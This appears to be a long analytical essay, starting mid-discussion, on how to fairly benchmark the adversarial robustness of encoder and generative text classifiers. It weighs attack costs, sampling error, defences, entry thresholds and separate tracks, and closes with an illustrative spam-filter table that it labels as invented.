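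Larger models needed fewer altered training texts than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. At every size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, so the attacker had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually disappear if the trend continues.

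A defended model of one kind could easily beat an undefended model of the other. A fair benchmark would have to apply the same defence to both, which is possible if the generative model is fine-tuned and open to further training.

### Generative classifiers and random noise

Turbal, Przybyła, Howe and their colleagues all tested discriminative classifiers, including those built on generative language models. Generative classifiers in the statistical sense, which score how likely the text is under each label, might behave differently. Kasa and colleagues compared five types of small classifier, all trained from scratch on nine datasets:

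- an encoder with a classification head
- a decoder that reads the text and then predicts the label (label-last)
- a decoder that starts from each label and scores the text (label-first)
- a masked model, which treats the label as one more hidden token to fill in
- a diffusion model, which learns to restore texts from which more and more tokens have disappeared

Kasa and colleagues tested these models with random noise rather than adversarial attacks. They deleted a share of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, and recorded how much noise it took to lower the F1 score by 10%. A higher figure means a more robust model.

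| Classifier | Deletion, 6 layers | Deletion, 12 layers | Replacement, 6 layers | Replacement, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with head | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Decoder, label-last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Decoder, label-first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Masked model | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion model | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

The encoder and the diffusion model were the most robust overall. The label-last decoder, which works most like a Llama fine-tuned to write its label, handled deleted tokens well but was the least robust of all the models to random tokens. Kasa and colleagues suggest that random tokens corrupt the context from which it predicts the label, whereas the label-first decoder can more easily discount a few strange words.

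Small differences in the table mean little. All the figures are consistent with scores measured in steps of ten percentage points and averaged over nine datasets. If so, a difference of 1.1 points is one step on one dataset. The encoder's 10-point lead over the 12-layer label-last decoder under replacement is more substantial, equivalent to one step on every dataset.

These results seem to conflict with *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025). According to Kasa and colleagues, that paper found that discriminative classifiers rely on shortcuts and are less robust than generative ones when the data change. A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as the name of a director whose films all got good reviews. Kasa and colleagues point out that the other paper studied shifts between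 datasets rather than noise. A third question is how generative classifiers cope with deliberate attacks, which Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had raised in 2019 in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*

### Why noise, shift and attack can give different rankings

A simplified example shows how both findings could be true. Suppose two classifiers read a positive review of ten words. The first uses only the director's name, and guesses if the name is missing. The second adds up evidence from all ten words, each of which contributes 0.4 towards "positive", and answers "positive" if the total, here 4, is above zero. Each random word also shifts this total, by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2.

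If random noise replaces three of the ten words, the first classifier loses the name in 30% of cases and guesses wrong in half of those, so it errs 15% of the time. The second has 2.8 points of evidence left from the other seven words, while the three random words add noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If that noise is normally distributed, the total falls below zero, and the second classifier errs, about 21% of the time. The first classifier, which uses a shortcut, is therefore more robust to random noise.

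If the data shift to reviews of films by other directors, the name never appears. The first classifier then guesses on every review and is wrong half the time. The second loses the evidence from one of its ten words, and its total is still 3.6.

An attacker who finds the director's name can remove everything the first classifier relies on by changing one word. To fool the second, the attacker has to find replacements that together lower the total by more than 4. If near-synonyms each lower it by only 0.5, the attacker needs nine changes, but if a few odd words have a much larger effect, two might be enough. The average effect of random words does not show which is the case, because an attacker looks for words with unusually large effects.

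Even without a clever search, an attack can succeed more often than random noise by making repeated attempts. Howe and colleagues let their RandomToken attack try up to 1,280 random strings per text. A model that makes an error on only one random string in 200 would look extremely robust in a test with random noise, but if the attempts were independent, 1,280 of them would produce at least one error 99.8% of the time.

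The noise results are therefore weak evidence about adversarial robustness for all five types of classifier. They do give one reason to test the label-last decoder carefully, because word-level attacks also put unexpected words into the context from which it predicts the label. But an attack such as TextFooler chooses replacements that fit the sentence, and the models in Kasa and colleagues' study had none of the pretraining that might help a larger decoder ignore words that don't fit.

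## How should the higher cost of large models be counted?

Researchers pay for the calls that an attack makes when they test a large model, and a company that uses the model pays for every message it classifies. Wang and Lin give both costs as reasons to leave generative models out. Testing is a one-off expense and often a small one, whereas the cost of use grows with the number of messages.

### The price of an attack

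On SST2, Wang and Lin's undefended BERT classified 1,667 of 1,821 test sentences correctly. TextFooler attacked those sentences with an average of 89.53 queries each, or about 149,000 in total. The table gives the same calculation for TextBugger and the other three ordinary classification tasks.

| Dataset | Texts attacked | TextFooler calls | TextBugger calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1,667 | 149,000 | 69,000 |
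| MR | 912 | 75,000 | 39,000 |
| MRPC | 1,456 | 181,000 | 106,000 |
| SciTail | 1,973 | 209,000 | 188,000 |

(For SciTail, Wang and Lin list 1,304 test pairs, but their percentages only fit 2,126, the number they list for validation.)

Testing one undefended model therefore takes about a million calls. The whole benchmark, with four encoders in nine versions each, takes roughly 50 million.

Valdes Gonzalez estimated that, at January 2026 prices, classifying a million SST-2 sentences would cost $7.79 with BERT on two rented processor cores, $192 with GPT-4o and $327 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those rates, the TextFooler run on SST-2 would cost about $1 with BERT, $29 with GPT-4o and $49 with Claude. All eight runs in the table would cost about $200 with GPT-4o, or somewhat more because the sentence pairs are longer. These figures assume that the hosted model returns the probabilities TextFooler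 needs and takes as many queries to fool as BERT, though a more robust model would take more.

BERT would also run quickly on a graphics card. At 500 short sentences a second, it would finish the TextFooler run in five minutes.

Using a downloaded generative model mainly takes computing time. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 trillion operations for a 76-token prompt. A graphics card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would get through a million such calls in seven hours and 50 million in two weeks. With their single card, it was therefore impractical for Wang and Lin to repeat the whole benchmark with Llama3-8B, but they could probably have attacked one undefended version. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run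 on a consumer card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, so a single card does not restrict researchers to very old models.

Attacks cost far more when the texts are longer or the search is more thorough. In the experiments by Przybyła and colleagues, TextFooler averaged 62 queries per propaganda sentence and 654 per rumour thread. A genetic attack, which repeatedly recombines its most promising rewordings, averaged 2,605 queries per thread. Running it on 415 threads takes about 1.1 million calls, more than all eight runs in the table combined. If the threads were as long as the film reviews in IMDB, those calls would cost about $900 with GPT-4o.

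Running all eight of their attacks on all four tasks in the untargeted setting takes about 6.5 million calls per model, and the genetic attack accounts for 38% of them. Averaged over the four models, it was the most successful attack only on propaganda, where it scored 0.49 and BERT-ATTACK scored 0.46. A benchmark that needs to limit calls could drop the genetic attack for every model and lose little. Dropping it only for the large models would test them less severely than the others.

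### What 400 texts can show

Przybyła and colleagues limited each test set to about 400 texts so that researchers could afford expensive attacks. Wang and Lin prefer full test sets because a small subset may misrepresent a model's performance. With a random sample, a researcher can calculate how large that risk is. If a model's accuracy under attack is p on n texts, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

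1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is 4.9 points either way on a sample of 400 texts and 2.3 points on SST2's full test set of 1,821. Sampling therefore cuts the cost by 78% but roughly doubles the margin of error.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the size of the effect. The defence TTSO++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3%, and 100 texts would have been enough to detect that gain. The undefended BERT and DeBERTa differ by only 2.0 points, and even with the full test set, the margin of error on that difference is 1.7 points if one treats the two results as independent.

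Researchers can narrow the margin of error by using the same texts to attack every model. Suppose an encoder classifies 200 of 400 texts correctly under attack and a generative model 176, a difference of 6 points. If each model were tested on a separate random sample, the margin on the difference would be 6.9 points, so the encoder's lead could easily be due to chance. If both are tested on the same 400 texts, the comparison depends only on the texts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the encoder alone is right on 52 and the generative model alone on 28, the margin shrinks to 4.3 points and the lead is statistically significant. The margin shrinks because the models tend to fail on the same texts. If their failures were unrelated, it would stay at 6.9 points.

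Attack success rates are less precise because they are based on fewer texts. In a sample of 400, a model with 77% clean accuracy has only 308 correct answers to attack, which raises the margin of error to as much as 5.6 points. Clean accuracy doesn't need to be estimated from a sample, because measuring it takes only one call per text. GPT-4o could classify all of SST2's test sentences for about 35 cents.

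### Cheaper attacks on expensive models

Trying stored adversarial texts first can reduce the number of queries a direct attack needs. Suppose a model classifies 340 of 400 texts correctly, and a direct attack needs 90 queries for each, or 30,600 in total. Trying one stored altered version of each text first takes 340 queries. If 102 of these versions fool the model, the direct attack has only 238 texts left, and the total, including the first 340 queries, falls to 21,760. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the remaining texts are likely to be harder to attack.

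Every model has to be tested on the same stored texts, preferably ones made by attacking models outside the comparison. Otherwise, some models face a stronger combined attack than others. The direct attack is still necessary, because stored texts test only whether attacks made against one model transfer to another.

A cap on queries sets the maximum cost in advance. An attack on 400 texts with at most 200 queries each makes no more than 80,000 calls, which would cost about $15 for GPT-4o on SST-2. Przybyła and colleagues recorded the number of queries but set no cap. They argue that limits vary between services, and that an attacker who knows the training data can train a substitute model and query it without limit.

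One capped run can cover several such situations if the program records the query at which each attack succeeded. The researcher can then report success rates after 10, 50 and 200 queries, similar to the curves that Howe and colleagues drew for computing power. But a fixed cap favours models tested on long texts. TextFooler queries the model with each word deleted in turn before it replaces any, so a 300-word review could use up 200 queries before the attack replaced a single word.

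### What a classifier costs in use

The table shows the median delay per request (in milliseconds) and the cost per million requests (in dollars) that Valdes Gonzalez measured for the short texts in SST-2 and the full reviews in IMDB.

| Model | SST-2 delay | SST-2 cost | IMDB delay | IMDB cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 98 | 5 | 235 | 12 |
| BERT | 147 | 8 | 480 | 25 |
| RoBERTa | 133 | 7 | 622 | 33 |
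| GPT-4o | 377 | 192 | 345 | 843 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 326 | 387 | 395 | 1,538 |
| Claude | 1,394 | 327 | 1,313 | 1,175 |
| Claude, with examples | 1,109 | 600 | 1,315 | 2,120 |

The abstract describes the encoders as one to two orders of magnitude better on both cost and latency, which is right for cost but exaggerated for latency. The largest latency gap in the table is 14-fold, and on IMDB, GPT-4o was faster than BERT and RoBERTa. The encoders ran on two processor cores, and a graphics card would probably have made them much faster.

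The encoder costs also count only time when the server is busy. A company that kept the same server on all month would pay about $137, enough for GPT-4o to classify 700,000 SST-2 sentences. Below that monthly volume, GPT-4o could be cheaper. The estimates also leave out the cost of labelling training data. If each label cost 10 cents, the 6,920 labelled sentences that Wang and Lin used for SST-2 would cost $692, as much as running GPT-4o on 3.6 million sentences.

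Aarab compared speed on a common set of graphics cards and found that embedding models offered the best balance of speed and accuracy without labelled examples from the task. Large generative models were accurate but slow. One advantage of embedding models is that developers can compute the label vectors once and store them.

To combine accuracy, cost and latency, Valdes Gonzalez uses this score:

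F1 / cost × exp(−latency / τ)

Here τ represents how much delay a company can tolerate. DistilBERT, the cheapest model, ranks first on all four datasets. But dividing by cost lets a useless model rank first if it is cheap enough. A program that labels every review positive has a macro-F1 of 33 on balanced data and costs almost nothing to run, so it would rank above DistilBERT.

Putting a price on errors avoids this problem. On IMDB, GPT-4o makes about 12,700 fewer errors per million reviews than RoBERTa and costs $810 more, or 6.4 cents per avoided error. GPT-4o is worth the extra money if an error costs the company more than that.

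The same calculation can include robustness. Suppose a generative model and an encoder are equally accurate on clean text, but the generative model is 10 points more accurate under attack, and attackers alter 5% of messages. The generative model then makes 5,000 fewer errors per million messages. If it costs $185 more per million messages, as GPT-4o does compared with BERT on SST-2, each avoided error costs 3.7 cents.

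### Matching by size, operations, time or money

A benchmark can also set a limit and compare only the models that stay within it. The choice of limit can change which model wins, as Valdes Gonzalez's IMDB results show.

| Limit | Models that qualify | Most accurate (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All seven | Claude, with examples (96.5) |
| Median delay of 400 ms | DistilBERT, GPT-4o with and without examples | GPT-4o, with examples (96.2) |
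| $100 per million reviews | The three encoders | RoBERTa (94.8) |
| Both | DistilBERT | DistilBERT (92.7) |

These scores are for unattacked text, but a robustness ranking would depend on the limit in the same way. Prices and delays also vary with the provider and the hardware, so they describe a service at a particular time more than a model.

Parameter count is a more stable measure, and it suits experiments on architecture, such as Weller and colleagues' matched pairs. But it can be a poor guide to the computation a prediction takes, because a prompted model has to process the instruction as well as the text. If a 26-token review becomes a 76-token prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model performs over 200 times as many operations as BERT does on the review alone, although it has only about 73 times as many parameters.

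Parameter counts can also overstate the difference in computation. Without labeled training examples for the task, an encoder trained on natural language inference needs one pass for each possible label, while Aarab's prompted models process the text and all the labels in a single pass. Suppose a 300-token text has 20 possible labels, each with a 10-token description. An encoder with 304 million parameters processes 310 tokens 20 times, which takes about 3.8 trillion operations. A generative model with 4 billion parameters processes one prompt of about 560 tokens, which takes about 4.5 trillion. The generative model has 13 times as many parameters but performs only 1.2 times as many operations. A fine-tuned encoder with a classification head would need only one pass, so it would keep its full advantage in computation.

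### Could an encoder spend the savings on robustness?

If two systems have the same budget, there is no good reason to limit the cheaper one to a single undefended model. For the price of one GPT-4o call on SST-2, a company could run BERT 24 times, so it could combine the predictions of several encoders by voting.

Voting does not always help. If an altered text has a 40% chance of fooling each of five encoders, independently, it fools the majority 32% of the time, but if each chance is 60%, it fools the majority 68% of the time. Real encoders also share weaknesses, and an attacker can search for texts that fool the whole group. A benchmark would therefore have to attack the ensemble directly. A TextFooler run on SST2 against five encoders the size of BERT would still cost only about $6.

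Adversarial training increases the compute needed to train a model, but not the compute needed for each prediction. Wang and Lin measured how much several defences lengthened RoBERTa's training. The last two columns give accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Defence | Training time, SST2 | Training time, MRPC | Accuracy under attack, SST2 | Accuracy under attack, MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
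| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 23.5 | 10.6 |
| TTSO++ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 48.9 | 50.4 |

Even PGD, the slowest of these defences, costs little compared with a hosted model. If ordinary training cost $1 in computing time, PGD would add about $9 on MRPC, less than the extra cost of running GPT-4o instead of BERT on 50,000 short sentences. But PGD training, which took ten times as long as ordinary training, left RoBERTa slightly less accurate under attack on MRPC. TTSO++ cost less than PGD and scored far higher, although overconfidence may explain some of its gain.

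The same freedom should also apply to generative models. A company could fine-tune a generative model with one of these defences, or combine the model's answers to several prompts, and the extra calls would count towards the budget.

### Falling prices

Any exclusion based on cost should be dated, because costs fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise research by Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimate that this cost falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

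*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of using language models falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

If costs fell 13-fold a year, a TextFooler run that cost $29 in January 2026 would cost about $2 a year later. GPT-4o's level of performance would become as cheap as BERT on SST-2 in about 15 months, if BERT's cost stayed the same. However, none of the five benchmarks tests text classification. Part of the fall may also come from shorter reasoning in models such as o3, which reason at length before they answer. GPT-4o couldn't save money that way in Valdes Gonzalez's tests, because it wrote only one token per review. The trend also describes the cost of a fixed level of performance, so a researcher who always wants the newest model may save less.

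Wang and Lin presented their benchmark in January 2025, and cost arguments from that time need to be recalculated. At January 2026 prices, cost was already a weak reason to exclude large models from a test on a few hundred short texts. It remains a stronger reason for attacks that need thousands of queries per text, and for companies that classify very large numbers of messages.

Cheaper models also help attackers. Sultana and colleagues' attack uses up to 32 language model calls per text, in addition to its calls to the target. As language model calls get cheaper, an attacker can afford more rounds of rewriting, so a query cap that is realistic in 2026 may soon be too low.

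## Which models belong in which comparison?

Whether a model belongs in a benchmark depends on what the benchmark is for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, recommends that researchers state the intended interpretation, the population, the test protocol and the decision at stake before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that definitions of what the benchmarks measure were often missing or contested.

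People may test the robustness of text classifiers to rank defences, choose a classifier to deploy, measure how architecture affects robustness, or find a model for a task without labelled data. Each aim requires a different list of models.

### Ranking defences

To rank defences, a researcher has to test them all on the same model. Encoders alone are enough for this, so Wang and Lin's comparison of eight defences does not need to include Llama. But its ranking applies only to encoders, since a defence can work differently on another model.

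In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested the same defences on three models: a BERT-based retriever that finds passages for a search query, a Qwen3-0.6B-based reranker that sorts them, and a Llama-3.2-3B-based reward model that rates chatbot answers. The Qwen and Llama models had a new output layer that produces a score instead of text.

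Because all three models score texts, Tamber and colleagues could define attacks the same way for each. Some attacks edit an irrelevant passage or a worse answer until it outscores a better one. Others insert an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeed if the text's score rises. The editing attacks could test 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, for a maximum of about 131,000.

Training on simple edits, such as typos and swapped words, also made all three models harder to fool with a different kind of edit, word replacements chosen using gradients. The average number of steps needed to fool the model rose from 16 to 20 for the retriever, from 62 to 106 for the reranker and from 94 to 176 for the reward model.

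Training on simple edits did not reliably protect models against inserted sentences. The success rate of inserted sentences barely changed against the retriever (31% before training, 30% after) and rose slightly against the reranker (from 21% to 23%). Training on inserted text cut these rates to 10% and 0.2%, respectively.

Training on inserted text affected resistance to edits differently in each model. The gradient-guided attack needed 142 steps instead of 94 against the reward model, but 52 instead of 62 against the reranker, and the BERT retriever hardly changed. Testing only the retriever would have missed both effects.

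The study's results cannot be used to rank the three models. To succeed against the retriever, an edited passage had to outrank 8.8 million others, while against the reranker it had to outrank about 100. Tamber and colleagues attacked the reward models on 100 prompts that every version had judged correctly. This shared set lets readers compare the defended and undefended reward models with each other, but not with the retriever or the reranker.

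### Choosing a classifier to deploy

A company that expects attacks should compare every model it could realistically use, by accuracy under attack and cost. It may have to choose between a fine-tuned BERT and a prompted commercial model, even though comparing the two is a poor test of the effect of architecture.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned Ettin encoders with prompted language models and with Llama Guard, a generative model fine-tuned for safety classification. The task is to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The Ettin encoders come from Weller and colleagues' matched pairs and follow the design of ModernBERT.

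The encoders learned from the majority vote of seven language-model judges on 563,216 answers. The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.67. Keeping only the answers with a clear vote raised Fleiss' kappa to 0.81 but discarded 45% of the data.

The table shows results on 42,899 other answers. The first column names each judging method, with the underlying model in brackets.

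| Judge | F1 | Harmful answers missed | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 76.7 | 20.8% | 5.1% |
| SorryBench (GPT-4o-mini) | 70.6 | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench (Llama 3.3 70B) | 61.5 | 49.3% | 3.1% |
| Ettin encoder, 150 million parameters | 54.7 | 42.2% | 4.8% |
| Ettin encoder, 400 million parameters | 44.9 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.5 | 65.8% | 3.5% |
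| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 31.9 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The smaller encoder had a higher F1 score than Llama Guard but a lower one than three of the prompted judges. On a server that cost $22.03 an hour, the encoder classified 244.8 texts a second and Llama Guard classified 1.31, so a million texts would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard. Llama Guard hardly got faster when it processed more texts at once, so a better set-up might narrow the gap. Jeon and colleagues did not measure the speed of the three judges that beat the encoder, although a buyer would need that comparison most.

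The smaller encoder did worst on conversations that spread the harmful intent over several messages, where it missed 50.6% of harmful answers and the larger encoder missed 11.6%. Jeon and colleagues call multi-turn conversations a fundamental limitation of encoders, but they gave the encoders only the last question and answer. Weller and colleagues trained Ettin on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, so the encoders could have read many of these conversations in full.

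The accuracy figures are less reliable than the speed measurements. According to Jeon and colleagues, the correct labels describe the prompts, so a judge can lose points for recognising a harmless answer to a harmful prompt. The results also imply that only about 5% of the answers had a harmful label, which seems very low for prompts from two safety benchmarks. On a subset where the judges largely agreed, the smaller encoder's F1 score rises to 80 and the Claude judge's to 99.9, but selecting answers by the judges' votes favours the judges.

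The attacks in this study targeted only the chatbots. A company would still need to know how accurate each classifier remains when an attacker rewords text to get past it. It could also consider combining models. Jeon and colleagues suggest using an encoder as a first filter and passing difficult cases to a language model.

### Finding the effect of architecture

Only matched pairs of models can show whether architecture affects robustness. Weller and colleagues kept even the number of layers, vector sizes and learning rates the same within each pair.

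Weller and colleagues trained their encoders and generative models with identical settings, adapted from the recipe for ModernBERT, an encoder. The comparison would be unfair if those settings suited one architecture better, so they tested for this by comparing their models with others of similar size. Their encoders beat ModernBERT and their generative models beat Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2, so the recipe does not seem to have held either kind back.

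For a robustness test, both models also need the same classification head, the same number of fine-tuning attempts and the same attacks. Even then, the encoders' clean accuracy is two to four points higher on the one task tested. Weller and colleagues saved more than 200 intermediate versions of each model, so a researcher could compare the finished generative model with an earlier version of the encoder that has the same clean accuracy. That encoder would have had less pretraining, so it makes sense to report the comparison between the finished models too.

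### Tasks without labelled data

If a task has no labelled examples, prompted models are the main candidates for comparison, and fine-tuned encoders fit less well. Aarab allows no labelled examples from the benchmark's tasks for training or for choosing a model. The same rule should apply to choosing prompts, because a researcher who tries ten prompts on labelled texts and keeps the best one is using labels.

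A comparison of models that haven't been trained on labelled data for the task can still include encoders trained on natural language inference, embedding models and rerankers. In Aarab's tests, the highest-scoring model was a reranker, which a benchmark of only general-purpose prompted models would have left out. A fine-tuned encoder could appear outside the ranking to show how much labelled data would help.

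Aarab could not rule out that some models' pretraining data included the public test sets. Such overlap could also distort a robustness score. A model that has memorised a review and its label may classify the original correctly but not a reworded version, which would make it look more fragile than it is.

### A minimum clean accuracy

The best argument for an entry threshold is that useless models can get perfect robustness scores. *Dynaboard* (2021), a platform that ranks models on several measures, defines robustness as how often a prediction stays the same after typos and small paraphrases. In sentiment classification, a program that always gives the most common label scored 100 on robustness but only 36 on F1, while DeBERTa scored 79 on robustness. The program's overall score was slightly higher than that of FastText, a simple older classifier with an F1 score of 53.

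*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Models could abstain, but a single confident error lost the contest. A model that always abstained would never have lost, so entrants first had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly. A benchmark that ranks models by accuracy under attack has less need for such a threshold, since errors on unaltered texts already lower the score.

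The organisers also have to decide where to set the accuracy threshold. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021), which measures the speed and energy use of very small devices, bases it on a reference model. The reference image classifier reached 86.5% accuracy, so entrants had to reach 85%. The threshold prevents them from gaining speed by giving up accuracy.

The choice of reference model can determine which models qualify for a comparison. Suppose a benchmark for film reviews set its threshold 1.5 points below the reference model's score. In Wang and Lin's results for SST2, the threshold would be 90.0% with BERT as the reference. Llama3-8B would qualify if the prompt asked for reasoning (90.1%) but not otherwise (89.5%). With DeBERTa as the reference, the threshold would be 93.7%, and BERT would not qualify.

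A fixed threshold would also remove hard tasks. The best F1 scores on *Dynaboard*'s four tasks were between 70 and 81, so a minimum of 85 would have left no models on any of them. Robustness still matters on hard tasks such as hate speech detection, which was one of the four.

It is easier to defend a threshold just above the score of a program that always gives the most common label. This threshold would exclude that program and the BERT model with 48% accuracy in Gidatkar and colleagues' study, without excluding every model on a difficult task.

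### Separate tracks

Separate tracks allow strict comparisons without excluding other models. MLPerf Tiny has a closed division, in which everyone uses the same models and datasets, and a more flexible open division. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the same split for data centres, where entrants in the open division may retrain the model or use a different one. Each open entry names its model, so readers can see what changed.

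Separate tracks for text classifiers would discourage readers from attributing the gap between a prompted Llama and a fine-tuned BERT to architecture. It would be better to divide the tracks by whether a model has trained on the task's labels, with another track for matched pairs. Dividing them into encoders and generative models would work badly. Aarab points out that many modern embedding models come from generative models, which blurs the distinction. Tamber and colleagues' reranker is also hard to place, because it is a generative model that can no longer generate text.

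The drawback of separate tracks is that a company choosing a classifier has to compare models across them, which it can do only if every track uses the same texts and attacks.

### Admitting every model

The case for including every model is that readers can ignore a result they don't need but cannot recover one that is missing. Readers also have different needs. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to rank search systems: set a maximum cost and rank by accuracy, set a minimum accuracy and rank by cost, or combine everything into a weighted score. With full results, each reader can choose one of these and set the limits.

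A single weighted score is less useful because the weights can decide the ranking. FastText was last of seven models in *Dynaboard*'s default ranking for sentiment but rose to third when a user gave more weight to speed and memory.

Full reporting has to include the hardware. Santhanam and colleagues found that two papers reported delays of 220 and 691 milliseconds for the same search system. In their own tests, one system was cheaper to run on a server that cost 3.5 times as much, because it ran four times as fast there.

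A benchmark may still have to exclude some models because its attacks cannot test them properly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which ranks image classifiers, sets no minimum accuracy but excludes models with random components or without usable gradients. These properties often make standard attacks fail without making a model much more robust. Croce and colleagues plan to lift the restrictions if reliable tests become available.

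Under a similar rule for text, a TextFooler benchmark would exclude a hosted model that returns only labels, however accurate it was, but would admit a Llama model with a classification head. Returning only labels is a better reason for exclusion than low clean accuracy, because excluding such models prevents misleading robustness scores.

The most useful general benchmark would include every model that its attacks can test, group the results into tracks, and let readers set their own accuracy thresholds.

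### An invented results table

All figures in this table are invented. They describe spam filters tested on the same 1,000 messages, with at most 200 queries per message. The common-correct column gives the attack success rate on messages that every model in the same track classified correctly before the attack. Costs are per million messages.

| Track | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate, common-correct | Attacker sees | Cost |
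|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Encoder, 150 million | 95.0% | 62.0% | 33% | Labels | $8 |
| Task labels | Same encoder, stronger attacker | 95.0% | 38.0% | 59% | Probabilities | $8 |
| Task labels | Same encoder, with a defence | 94.5% | 72.0% | 22% | Labels | $8 |
| Task labels | Generative, 8 billion, with head | 96.0% | 76.0% | 20% | Labels | $120 |
| No task labels | Encoder trained on inference | 86.0% | 48.0% | 43% | Labels | $30 |
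| No task labels | Generative, 8 billion, prompted | 90.0% | 64.0% | 27% | Labels | $150 |
| No task labels | Hosted model, prompted | 94.0% | 74.0% | 19% | Labels | $300 |
| Matched pair | Encoder, 400 million | 95.5% | 42.0% | 55% | Probabilities | $15 |
| Matched pair | Generative, 400 million | 94.0% | 41.5% | 55% | Probabilities | $15 |

An online marketplace with 10,000 labelled messages is choosing a filter. Spammers can see only whether a message got through, so the marketplace can skip the rows in which the attacker sees probabilities. It can compare the other models across the first two tracks because they faced the same messages and attack. The generative model with a classification head has the highest accuracy before and under attack. The hosted model comes close under attack but costs more than twice as much.

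The main alternative, the defended encoder, costs $112 less per million messages than the generative model but makes 15,000 more errors per million unaltered messages and 40,000 more per million altered by spammers. Avoiding an error with the generative model therefore costs between 0.3 and 0.75 cents, depending on how many messages spammers alter. If an error costs the marketplace more than a cent, it should choose the generative model. If it can spend only $50 per million messages, it should choose the defended encoder.

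A researcher who wants to know whether architecture affects robustness would look at the matched pair instead. The 8-billion-parameter model with a head beats the undefended small encoder by 14 points under attack, but it is also more than 50 times as large. The matched models, at 400 million parameters, are half a point apart under attack and have the same success rate on the common-correct messages. The 14-point lead therefore probably comes from size or pretraining, although architecture could still have an effect at 8 billion parameters.
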